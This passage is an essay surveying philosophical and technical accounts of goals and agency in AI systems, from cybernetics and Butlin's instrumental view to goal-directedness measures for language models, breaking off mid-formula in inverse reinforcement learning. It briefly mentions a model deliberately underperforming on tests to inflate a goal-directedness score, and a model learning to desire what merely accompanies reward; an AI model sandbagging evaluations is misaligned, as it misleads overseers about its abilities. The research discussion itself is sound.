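During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that reduce the gap between the present state of affairs and a target. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) generalized this into an account of purpose that considers only an object's inputs and outputs.

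On this account, an object's behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. A clock's movement is not purposeful, although someone built the clock for a purpose, because the hands are not moving towards a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo's movement is purposeful. The torpedo uses signals from the target to detect how far it is off course, and turns to reduce the error. This is negative feedback, and Rosenblueth and colleagues call purposeful behaviour "teleological" only when negative feedback controls it. They also recognise purposeful behaviour without feedback during the movement, such as a snake's strike, which is too fast for the snake to correct.

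The account helped explain how purposeful movement goes wrong. A machine that chases a moving light and overcorrects will swing more and more widely until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum do much the same when they lift a glass of water to their mouths. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls feedback in voluntary movement.

A standard objection is that people can seek things that don't exist. Explorers searched for El Dorado, but no signals from El Dorado corrected their course. A defender can drop the requirement that signals come from the goal. A thermostat set to 30 degrees in a house that never gets above 20 still keeps the boiler running, because it compares the room's temperature with its setting. The goal is then whatever condition the internal setting specifies, even if that condition never comes about. This repair is sensible, but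 it requires a theory of what the internal setting represents, and Rosenblueth and colleagues had hoped to define purpose without looking inside the object.

The repaired account also implies that every thermostat has a goal. And it doesn't distinguish between a charging robot that learned to turn towards the light and one that an engineer wired to do so. The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks this difference matters.

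### What the image classifier lacks

Researchers in reinforcement learning routinely call the systems they train "agents". *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* objects that researchers who use the word assume the systems are agents when they should show it, and recommends the neutral term "policy". Butlin gives an argument for keeping "agent".

Dretske's three conditions explained how the bird's state came to represent red pellets, and they were also his conditions for agency. He counted an output as an action if a state with that kind of learning history caused it. Requiring learning excludes thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Dennett asked why evolution or design couldn't play the same role as learning. Butlin accepts the learning requirement for the sake of argument, without fully defending it.

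AlexNet, the image classifier, meets all three conditions but doesn't seem to have goals. It has the function of labelling images, but a heart has the function of pumping blood and doesn't seem to have goals either. Butlin argues that AlexNet lacks goals because it can't learn from the effects of its outputs. Its label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. Even if it did, the training procedure compares each label only with the correct one, so AlexNet could not learn to give a label because of what would follow.

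Butlin therefore proposes the instrumental view, on which something is an agent if and only if:

1. It produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning.
2. This process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs change later inputs influences it, and its function is to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

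The feedback that reinforcement learning promotes is reward. Butlin intends agency and having goals to go together, so the conditions for agency also determine which systems have goals.

### How an early move gets credit

A system that learned only from immediate reward would never learn to take a detour. Q-learning solves this problem by estimating the total reward that will follow from each action in each situation. DeepMind's Atari-playing system of 2015, DQN, used it to learn games from screen images and changes in the score. The estimate for action a in situation s is Q(s, a). After each action, the system computes the temporal-difference error:

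R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate there. The discount factor γ makes later reward count for less. The learning procedure then adds a fraction of the error, such as half, to the old estimate Q(s, a).

Suppose that a wall with a gap in it now divides the charging robot's pen. From its starting point, the robot can turn right to a weak charging pad, which earns 2 points and ends the trip. It can also turn left through the gap, which earns nothing, and then drive forward to the main charger, which earns 10. The robot has often used the pad, so its estimate for turning right is 2. Its estimates for turning left and driving forward are both 0, and γ is 0.9. While exploring, the robot happens to take the left route twice:

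| Trip | Move | R | γQ(s′, a′) | Old estimate | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn left | 0 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Drive forward | 10 | 0 (trip over) | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | Turn left | 0 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | Drive forward | 10 | 0 (trip over) | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |

The estimate for turning left doesn't change on the first trip. On the second, the turn leads to a situation where the best estimate is now 5, so the estimate for turning left rises to 2.25. This is higher than the 2 for turning right, so the robot will now turn left whenever it chooses the action with the highest estimate, even though the left turn itself has never brought any reward. After many more trips, the estimate for turning left would approach 9, which is 0.9 × 10.

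R-Max achieves this differently, by learning tables of where each action leads and how much reward each situation brings, then searching several steps ahead for the best sequence of actions. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that search ahead in this way have a form of agency that we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Monte Carlo control is a cruder method. It follows a fixed policy many times, averages the total reward that came after each action in each situation, and then changes the policy to favour the actions with higher averages. It keeps no record of where an action led, but Butlin still counts it as sensitive to instrumental value because where the action led affected the total. The original charging robot should qualify too, since it learns by strengthening the moves that came before it earned a point.

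If Monte Carlo control is enough to give a system goals, artificial evolution seems to be enough too, because the scores of Floreano and Mondada's robots also depended on where their earlier movements had taken them. The instrumental view seems to exclude those robots because they didn't learn. But elsewhere in the 2022 paper, Butlin says that goals require a history of "learning or selection" of a particular kind. If selection is enough, the robots may have had goals, but so may the scarlet gilia, because natural selection also depends on how an organism's whole life goes. If selection is not enough, an animal that hunts purely by instinct has no goal in this sense. Butlin leaves most biological cases to later work.

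### Bandits, planners and frozen systems

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a system repeatedly chooses among several levers and has to find out which pays best. Pulling a lever doesn't change the situation the system faces next, so Butlin holds that systems built for such problems are not generally agents. However, a good bandit system sometimes pulls a lever with a poor record because the result may improve its later choices. Any such improvement comes from a change in the system rather than in the slot machines. Butlin's definition requires the outputs to affect later inputs from the environment, but it is unclear why a useful change should count only if it happens outside the system.

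Butlin also excludes planners that receive their model of the environment from a programmer, on the grounds that they learn nothing. An R-Max system might learn exactly the same model by exploring, and the two would then use the same calculation to choose the same steps, picking each step because of where it leads. The planner looks like a clear case of doing one thing for the sake of another. Anyone who thinks Dennett's question about learning is a good one has little reason to exclude the planner.

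Engineers often stop a system from learning once it performs well enough. Butlin thinks that such a frozen system is still an agent because the right sort of learning still explains its outputs. For the same reason, a system becomes an agent gradually during training. If agency instead depended on still being able to learn, an untrained network that acts at random would already be an agent, and freezing a skilled one would end its agency. Butlin's view seems better, since a person with brain damage who can no longer form new habits may still go to the kitchen to get food.

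### A perfect mimic

Suppose an engineer records the trained robot's light readings and wheel commands in every situation it could meet. The engineer then uses supervised learning to train a new network to give the same command for each reading, and puts this network in a second robot. The two robots behave identically, but Butlin says only the first is an agent. The second robot's training compared its commands with the recorded ones. The recordings contained left turns because left turns lead to the charger, but the second robot's learning procedure was not sensitive to where the turns led.

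If Butlin is right, no test of how the two frozen robots behave could show which of them has a goal. If learning were switched on and someone moved the charger, the first robot's rewards would gradually change its route, while the mimic would keep to the old one until someone made new recordings. Behaviour over time can therefore show how a system learns, but Butlin's view also applies to systems that have stopped learning.

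This view has some plausibility, because if one pupil works out a sum and another copies the answer, only the first has done the sum. But the pupils differ in what goes on in their heads as they write, and the robots may not differ even in that way. If the supervised training happened to produce the same connection strengths, the robots would be identical in their internal workings and their behaviour, and Butlin would still deny that the mimic has a goal. Butlin accepts a similar conclusion about Swampman, that he would not be an agent at first.

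The mimic's case is harder than Swampman's, however, because its resemblance to the original is not accidental. Suppose the engineer copies the original's connection strengths into a third robot. Most people would expect this copy to inherit whatever goal the original had. If it didn't, a trained system would lose its goals when its developers moved it to another computer. But copying connection strengths is no more sensitive to instrumental value than supervised learning is, so Butlin needs to explain why copying a network passes on its goal when copying its behaviour does not.

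In a method called algorithm distillation, researchers record reinforcement learning systems as they improve, then train a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to predict the systems' next actions. Butlin's talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* uses this as an example of a network that can link rewards in its input with its earlier actions and change its behavior in response. The transformer mimics the systems' learning as well as the result. It seems wrong to deny that it is sensitive to instrumental value merely because its original training was supervised.

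Butlin's later criterion handles this case better. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, lecture slides about Butlin's 2024 work and a rival account, an agent is anything that can produce outputs that may be explained by its sensitivity to instrumental value. A system has this sensitivity if it responds to information about goals by changing itself in ways that make it better at reaching them over several steps. The distilled network could meet this standard, but the robot that only copies wheel commands would not.

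*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) drops the requirement of a particular history and identifies agency with the ability to model what would follow from different possible actions. A planner therefore qualifies no matter who supplied its model, but a mimic qualifies only if it models the results of its actions. DQN probably doesn't qualify, because it estimates reward but has no model of where its actions lead. Butlin argues that theories based on what happens just before an action struggle to distinguish DQN from AlexNet, since neither reasons much about its next output, but this is a problem only for someone already convinced that DQN has a goal.

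People who mainly want to predict what an AI system will do may not care about its history. *Resources for Chapter 3*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses "wants" for any system that reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, adapting to changes and anticipating obstacles. The mimic steers its robot as reliably as the original does, so for predicting behavior it would be unwise to ignore a system because it learned by imitation.

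### Functions and goals

A robot's training history affects what counts as success for it. If someone removes the charger from the corner and both robots still drive there, the original fails by the standard of its training, which kept left turns because they led to current. The mimic succeeds by the standard of its own training, because it was trained to reproduce a command and did so.

For Butlin, functions and goals both set standards of success, but a function belongs to a feature of a system, while a goal belongs to the whole system and applies across a sequence of interactions. L may therefore have the function of signalling where the light is, while the robot has the goal of reaching some further outcome. Each turn is then good or bad depending on whether it helps the robot reach that outcome. AlexNet has internal patterns with functions, but it never gives one output to make a later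 one more successful.

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, accepts that AI systems can pursue goals but emphasises that people set them. In Popa's example, an app that monitors mental health overestimates a user's risk of self-harm when its information is unclear. This makes sense only because the designers want people to seek help, and any goals the app sets itself are sub-goals of the designers' goals. Popa concludes that moral responsibility stays with people, which seems right for such an app. But a goal's origin doesn't show who has it, since a person can really pursue a goal that someone else gave them.

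### Models trained to predict text

A model's outputs don't affect its later inputs in next-word prediction training, just as in AlexNet's training, so Butlin concluded in 2022 that models trained only in this way are not agents. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* similarly argues that such training gives a model no apparent incentive to take steps that bring benefits beyond a single prediction.

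When a language model writes a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but the model did not learn to take advantage of this. Some translation programs look ahead by comparing several possible sentences before choosing one. Butlin doesn't count this as agency, because the output is the whole sentence, and the program doesn't choose it for its effect on later inputs.

A text predictor is also a kind of mimic, since much of its training text describes people pursuing goals. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy" of treating the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. For instance, a predictor may have learned to search for ways of reaching an end because this helps it predict what a character in a story will do. Butlin would still deny that the predictor is an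 agent if the search served only to predict the next word, but Butlin also described how a predictor could become part of an agent. A chatbot could choose its remarks for what they led to if it could predict how a user would respond to each possible remark and evaluate the resulting conversations.

Training on human judgments gives a model something closer to this. The reward depends on the whole answer, so an early word can become more probable because of what it makes possible later. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* reports Butlin's verdict that chatbots trained this way are agents, with the reservation that their training covers single prompts and not whole conversations. This reservation could undermine the verdict. If the whole answer counts as one output, the model gives one answer, receives one reward and moves on to an unrelated prompt. That is close to a bandit problem, and Butlin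 doesn't generally count systems that solve bandit problems as agents. The verdict therefore depends on counting each word as a separate output, although Butlin counted a translated sentence as a single output.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks removes this difficulty. Suppose developers train a model to repair software. The model runs a program, reads the error message, opens a file, edits a line and runs the tests, and it receives reward only if the tests pass. Opening the file earns no reward itself, but it determines what the model reads next. If training makes the steps of successful attempts more probable, then training is sensitive to instrumental value in much the same way as Monte Carlo control. Such a model meets both of Butlin's conditions, whether we count words or whole commands as its outputs.

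Most of what this model can do may still come from learning to predict text, with reinforcement making some of its existing behaviors more common. Since Butlin thinks agency comes in degrees, a model might be an agent to a considerable degree when it repairs software and hardly at all when it continues a poem.

Some systems adapt without any change to the model's connections. In a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues, a language model controlled 25 characters in a simulated town. A program stored each character's memories and goals and included the relevant ones in the model's input. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and coordinated the event. According to the slides, Butlin counts these characters as agents because their memories and periodic reflection let them learn systematically which actions help. He considers chatbots without further training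 borderline because it is unclear how systematically they learn from the text in their input.

But Butlin thinks a system can pursue a goal without desiring it. In a thought experiment by Warren Quinn, a man called Radioman turns on every radio he can but sees no value in doing so. Butlin holds that a desire must play a part in practical reasoning, and that its owner must have acquired it through processes that tend to make desires fit together. The characters in the simulated town fail the second requirement because their designers fixed their goals. So even if the charging robot has a goal, it may not want anything in the way people do.

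### Reward and what the system is after

Meeting Butlin's conditions shows at most that a system has some goal. Butlin explains a system's actions by their contribution to greater reward, but as with the charging robot, this doesn't settle whether the system's goal is reward itself or something that accompanied the reward.

A system may not even respond to reward. As Butlin points out in the talk on conscious experience, in a simple form of reinforcement learning the procedure changes the network's connections after the network has processed its input, so the reward doesn't affect how the network processes that input. If the engineer unplugs the points counter after training, the robot will drive to the charger as before. Reward is a more plausible goal for a network like the one in algorithm distillation, whose input includes its past rewards.

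*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* illustrates the difference between reward and desire with a story about a demon that edits an agent's desires. When the agent gives an outcome 10 points of desire but the reward signal gives it −5, the demon adjusts the desires to reduce the mismatch. The demon doesn't understand what the desires mean, so it relies on rules of thumb, such as changing the value of whatever the agent is thinking about at the time. An agent trained this way could easily end up desiring something that only tended to accompany reward.

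Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, deny that increasing reward is a goal in the strict sense at all, because there is no particular amount to reach and so no point at which one has achieved it. They define a goal as a set of states that an agent desires to bring about by its own action, where differences among those states don't matter to the agent. The agent must also be able to detect the effects of what it does. A robot that reaches for a cup, for example, has to locate both the cup and its own hand. In the simplest case, the reward is

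r = −‖x* − f(a)‖²

where x* is the position of the cup and f(a) is where action a puts the hand. Reward is highest when the two coincide. Rolf and Asada prove that, with some additional terms, they can rewrite any reward function in this form. The result is useful for building robots, but it also means that finding a goal in a reward function is too easy to be evidence that a trained system has that goal.

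It is also doubtful that reward can express every goal. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) cites theoretical work suggesting that some meaningful goals don't reduce to maximising a reward signal. It defines a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat every route there as equivalent, but someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish the routes that pass a café. By the same reasoning, a robot seeking charge would treat lit and unlit chargers alike, while one seeking light would group the lit charger with a torch.

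## Judging from behaviour whether a system has goals

Butlin's account ties a system's goals to how it learned, so a robot and a second robot trained by supervised learning to mimic it can behave identically although only one of them has a goal. On another philosophical view, a system has goals if they are a good way to explain what it does, regardless of how it learned. If two robots behave identically, then on this view either both have a goal or neither does.

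### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from its material and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as its makers intended, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if the beliefs were true. Few people can trace a chess computer's calculations while playing against it, but a good player can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

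Interpretationism turns this strategy into a theory of what beliefs and desires are. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, a good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. If someone wants coffee and believes the café sells it, we can predict that they will go there this morning, won't want a fifth cup and may return tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to make these predictions. An apple's "desire" to reach the ground predicts almost nothing, because we can tell when the apple has it only by watching it fall.

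People can be wrong about which explanations are good. Someone who spent an hour with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, might be convinced that it wanted to help. Lederman and Mahowald think that person would be mistaken, because treating ELIZA as a table of stock replies predicts its behaviour, including its blunders, better than assuming it wanted to help.

The charging robot may fail the same test. "It wants to reach the charger" predicts its path in an undisturbed pen, but "it turns towards the brighter side" is just as easy to use and also predicts that the robot will follow a torch. Butlin would still credit the robot with a goal because of how it learned. An interpretationist would have more reason to agree if the robot could push open a door or find another way round when someone blocked its route, since a simple rule about brightness would no longer predict its behaviour.

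The philosopher Samir Okasha asks whether goal attributions in biology are objective facts, an anthropomorphic bias or a useful heuristic. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that biologists can explain how flatworms regenerate without assuming that the worms intend anything. But a mechanical explanation can't by itself rule out a goal, because human behaviour has a mechanical explanation too. For an interpretationist, a goal attribution can be both a heuristic and a fact, because working well enough as a heuristic is what makes it true. Anthropomorphic bias is still possible, as people's conversations with the chatbot ELIZA show.

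### Beliefs and wants in language models

People ask questions because they want to know something and believe the hearer may be able to tell them. In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) asks whether language models also converse for reasons.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that interpretationists have grounds to attribute beliefs to language models. Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for a list of facts about Lu. The model may answer that Lu reads French, teaches students and holds office hours. A full explanation would involve the model's training data and its learned connection strengths, and nobody could use it to predict the answer. The answer is easy to predict if we assume the model believes that Lu is a French history professor. Attributing a belief can help even if the belief is false. If the model invents the claim that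 Lu teaches at Harvard, and we assume it believes this, we can predict that it will also put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if the model contradicted itself on every further question, attributing beliefs to it would explain nothing.

On the opposing view, language models are more like libraries or photocopiers, which pass on what people have written and have no beliefs or desires of their own. Lederman and Mahowald defend this view against some objections but think it has trouble with new names. They asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a name for them and describe their life. It described a "Marion Starlight" who criticised the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. On a standard theory, giving someone a new name requires an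 intention to refer to them, which a library can't have.

Cappelen and Dever, who devised the SmartCredit example, offer a way to avoid this conclusion. On their theory, a program's output can have meaning because of what readers could learn from it, whether or not the program intends anything. Lederman and Mahowald object that this theory is too generous. If a frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain, people could learn about the weather from it, but the croak still wouldn't be an English word.

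These examples support attributing beliefs more than attributing goals. Inventing a name takes at most a brief intention, which the model formed because a user asked for one. A model can write as a miser in one conversation and as a saint in the next, so no simple set of desires predicts both. An interpretationist could attribute the miser's desires to the system only during that conversation, or could attribute to the model a general desire to do as the user asks. The better attribution would be the one that predicts more of the model's behaviour.

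In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act, so behaviour is only part of their evidence.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

"Explains well" is vague, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that researchers still have no established method for attributing goals to AI agents. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical version of Dennett's idea, which measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

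Their example is a mouse that can go left or right. Cheese lies on one side or the other with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. A utility function gives each outcome a number, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Real cheese-seekers make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues compare the mouse with a whole range of imperfect ones. For each average level of success, they take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. In this example, these "soft-optimal" policies have the form

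π_β(a | s) = exp(β U(a, s)) / Σ_b exp(β U(b, s))

where π_β(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, U(a, s) is the expected utility of that action, and the sum runs over every available action b. The number β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches always choosing the best.

The score of the mouse's actual policy, π, is its maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

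MEG(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ ( log₂ π_β(a | s) − log₂ (1/n) ) ]

Here n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. The first logarithm measures how well the assumed goal predicts an action, and the second measures how well random guessing predicts it.

If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction gives that action a probability of 1, and the score is

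log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit

If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the score is

0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 1 ≈ 0.28 bits

Someone who expected this mouse to succeed 90 per cent of the time would score only 0.21, because its failures would surprise them too much. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so 1 bit becomes 0.69 and 0.28 bits becomes 0.19.

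Oddly, a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit on this measure, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that reliable avoidance is no more accidental than reliable success, though they note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

When nobody knows what the goal might be, a program can search a set of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a simulated agent crossing a windy grid beside a cliff. They made the task easier by counting more squares as the goal, and scored the best policy for each version. The score for the actual goal, using natural logarithms, fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. An easier goal generally gives a lower score because more policies achieve it, so achieving it is weaker evidence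 that the agent was trying to. But when the program searched for a utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the actual goal did.

### A goal for every system

An observer with enough freedom in choosing which goals to attribute can make anything look goal-directed. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) make this precise by imagining a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, including any randomness in its responses. The theorist then invents an environment for the system, with a hidden signal that marks success. This environment covers both what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings and what it supposedly wants. The theorist may attribute those beliefs and that goal to the system if no other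 policy would have a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

The invented environment doesn't have to resemble the real one, so a system can have false beliefs. As it gains experience, the system revises its beliefs as though it had not yet succeeded, which McGregor and colleagues call "value-laden filtering". Suppose an agent's first move has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding and leading to room X, and otherwise leads to room Y. Action A would bring another success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y, but the agent can't tell the rooms apart. It should choose B, because if it is in X, it has already succeeded and a second success adds nothing. To an observer, it acts as if it were certain of being in Y.

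They prove that every system has at least one permissible interpretation. For a system that acts at random, the theorist can invent an environment in which nothing it does affects its chance of success. For a system that always responds the same way to the same history, the theorist can invent an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible, so that behaviour is the only optimal policy. A random policy can never be the only optimal one, because if it is optimal, so are the fixed policies it mixes.

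It isn't very informative to say that the charging robot turns left because it believes doing anything else would be a disaster. McGregor and colleagues agree that such attributions are rarely useful, but their framework doesn't yet provide a way to rank one interpretation above another. They suspect that a ranking will have to take account of limits on what a system can remember or compute. Until then, showing that a system behaves optimally for *some* goal is no evidence that it is an agent.

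MacDermott and colleagues face the same problem, since every system with fixed responses gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. They address it by defining goals over variables other than the system's own behaviour, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They therefore think that scoring a language model against the text it produces would reveal little. Another solution would be to penalise complicated goals, which would formalise the interpretationist's demand for explanations that are easy to use.

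### Separating effort from ability

A mouse that often misses the cheese may have little interest in it or a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their formula is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

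A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, even if they were poor, and a score of 0 means that it did no better than chance.

The models worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. When they had to find out the heights for themselves, they could measure a block as often as they liked, with a typical error of 10 per cent. Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately before giving the models the larger tasks:

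| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | find such an arrangement and build it, despite random changes to its actions and irrelevant text | the same, and building a given arrangement |
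| Combined | do all this without knowing the heights at first | all of the above |

For example, a tower of two blocks chosen at random from four is 15 centimetres tall on average. Suppose a model's errors in the separate measuring test imply that it could average 16.8, but its towers average only 16.2. Its score is then (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all now several generations old. Most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and seemed to fall slightly short only on information gathering and the combined task. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the blocks' heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them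 again, and then built its towers without doing so.

The score differs from ordinary performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it, so they scored lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on the same task but scored very high, because they built as well during the larger task as in the separate test. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

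Longer conversations might have made the models less accurate. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they organised the whole task themselves, so length wasn't the main reason for their low scores.

A low score may still reflect another goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The method also assumes that models make a full effort on the small tests. A model that held back equally on the small tests and the large tasks would seem less able than it is and could still get a high score. A high score is also weak evidence that a system has a goal of its own, since a pocket calculator uses all its ability on every sum and would score 1 at arithmetic. The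 method measures how fully a system uses its abilities towards a goal that someone has given it, which is useful when we already have reason to treat the system as an agent.

### Missing cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard object to these measures with variations on the mouse example. In one, the maze contains no cheese, so wandering at random works as well as any other strategy. They conclude that the definition, as it stands, counts every agent as directed at anything it cannot influence. In another, a stone replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up there whichever way it goes.

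MEG can deal with all three. If every policy has the same expected utility, the most random policy that achieves it is to choose at random, so the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally directed at the missing cheese. This is true but isn't a problem for MEG, because the score means that nothing the mouse does is evidence about whether it is pursuing cheese. They also object that the black hole's score depends on how one models the case. It does, because a mouse that prefers one route into the hole could score above 0 if the utility function distinguished the routes, but that score would be for a different goal.

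Rajcic and Søgaard allow that Everitt and colleagues' method might handle such cases better. Here, full use of the agent's abilities achieves no more than chance, so the method's formula gives 0 divided by 0 and therefore no score. This is reasonable when the task can't reveal any effort.

The empty maze exposes a different weakness in MEG. A mouse that searches every corner seems to want cheese, as the explorers wanted El Dorado, but it scores 0. McGregor and colleagues can describe this mouse as acting on a false belief that the maze contains cheese. MacDermott and colleagues would have to test it in a maze with cheese, or score it for something it can affect, such as how much of the maze it searches.

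Granularity, or how finely one describes a goal, is a harder problem. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Suppose each side of the maze has an upper and a lower track, and the mouse always takes the upper track on the side with the cheese. It has four possible actions, two of which lead to cheese. A soft-optimal cheese-seeker would choose each of those two with equal probability, so the mouse scores log₂ ½ − log₂ ¼ = 1 bit for the goal of getting cheese. It scores log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits for the goal of getting cheese *by the upper track*. The narrower goal therefore scores higher, even if the mouse takes the upper track only out of habit. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend heavily on the choice of variables, and recommend treating a score as the evidence those variables provide.

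Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation adds a second mouse. MEG treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment, but here each mouse's decision depends on the other's. If they are competing for the cheese, a mouse that walks away from it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To interpret one mouse, an observer has to consider what it thinks the other will do, which depends on what the other thinks it will do, and so on. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but they need strong assumptions about what each mouse knows, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

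This objection limits the measure but does not refute it. If the second mouse has settled habits, an experimenter can treat it as part of the first mouse's environment and calculate a score as before. If the second mouse is still learning, a score based on its old habits may soon be out of date. Language models that negotiate with people or with one another would raise the same problem.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system, and that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. They would prefer to study agents in realistic simulations with other agents and observe, for example, how persistently the agents act and how they respond to norms. They don't reject formal measures altogether, but want researchers to state the assumptions behind them.

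The objections don't support so strong a conclusion. A car's speed depends on what one measures it against, but once that is settled, it isn't a matter of opinion. Similarly, once someone has chosen the variables and utility function, a mouse's score doesn't depend on who calculates it. Several interpretations may predict its behaviour well, but many others will predict it badly.

Interpretationism still has a link to the observer, because an explanation that is easy for one predictor to use may be hard for another. A being that could predict people's behaviour from atomic physics would have no practical need for the intentional stance. An interpretationist can answer that the pattern in people's behaviour would exist even if that being had no use for it.

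The objection about granularity is the most serious, and more data from the same maze won't answer it. To learn whether the mouse is after the cheese or the upper track, we have to block the track and see where the mouse goes.

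## Inferring from behaviour which goal a system has

An observer could be sure that a mouse has a goal, and know what it does at every junction of its maze, without knowing which goal it has. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward for which a given policy would be the best one, the reverse of the usual problem of finding a policy that collects as much of a given reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They hoped that work on it would help machines learn from demonstrations and scientists find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

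### Many rewards for one policy

Consider again the charging robot in its divided pen. It can turn right to a weak charging pad, or turn left through a gap and drive on to the main charger. Suppose that this is its only choice and that it always turns left. Let p, g and c be the rewards for reaching the pad, the gap and the charger, and let γ, the discount factor, be 0.9. Turning left is a best choice whenever

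g + 0.9c ≥ p

The engineer's own rewards satisfy this, but so do many others:

| Reward for pad, gap and charger | Value of turning right | Value of turning left | What the robot would be after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 10 | 2 | 9 | as much charge as possible |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.9 | the main charger and nothing else |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | going through the gap |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

Ng and Russell proved a general version, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate. A policy π is optimal for a list of rewards R exactly when, for every action a,

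(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

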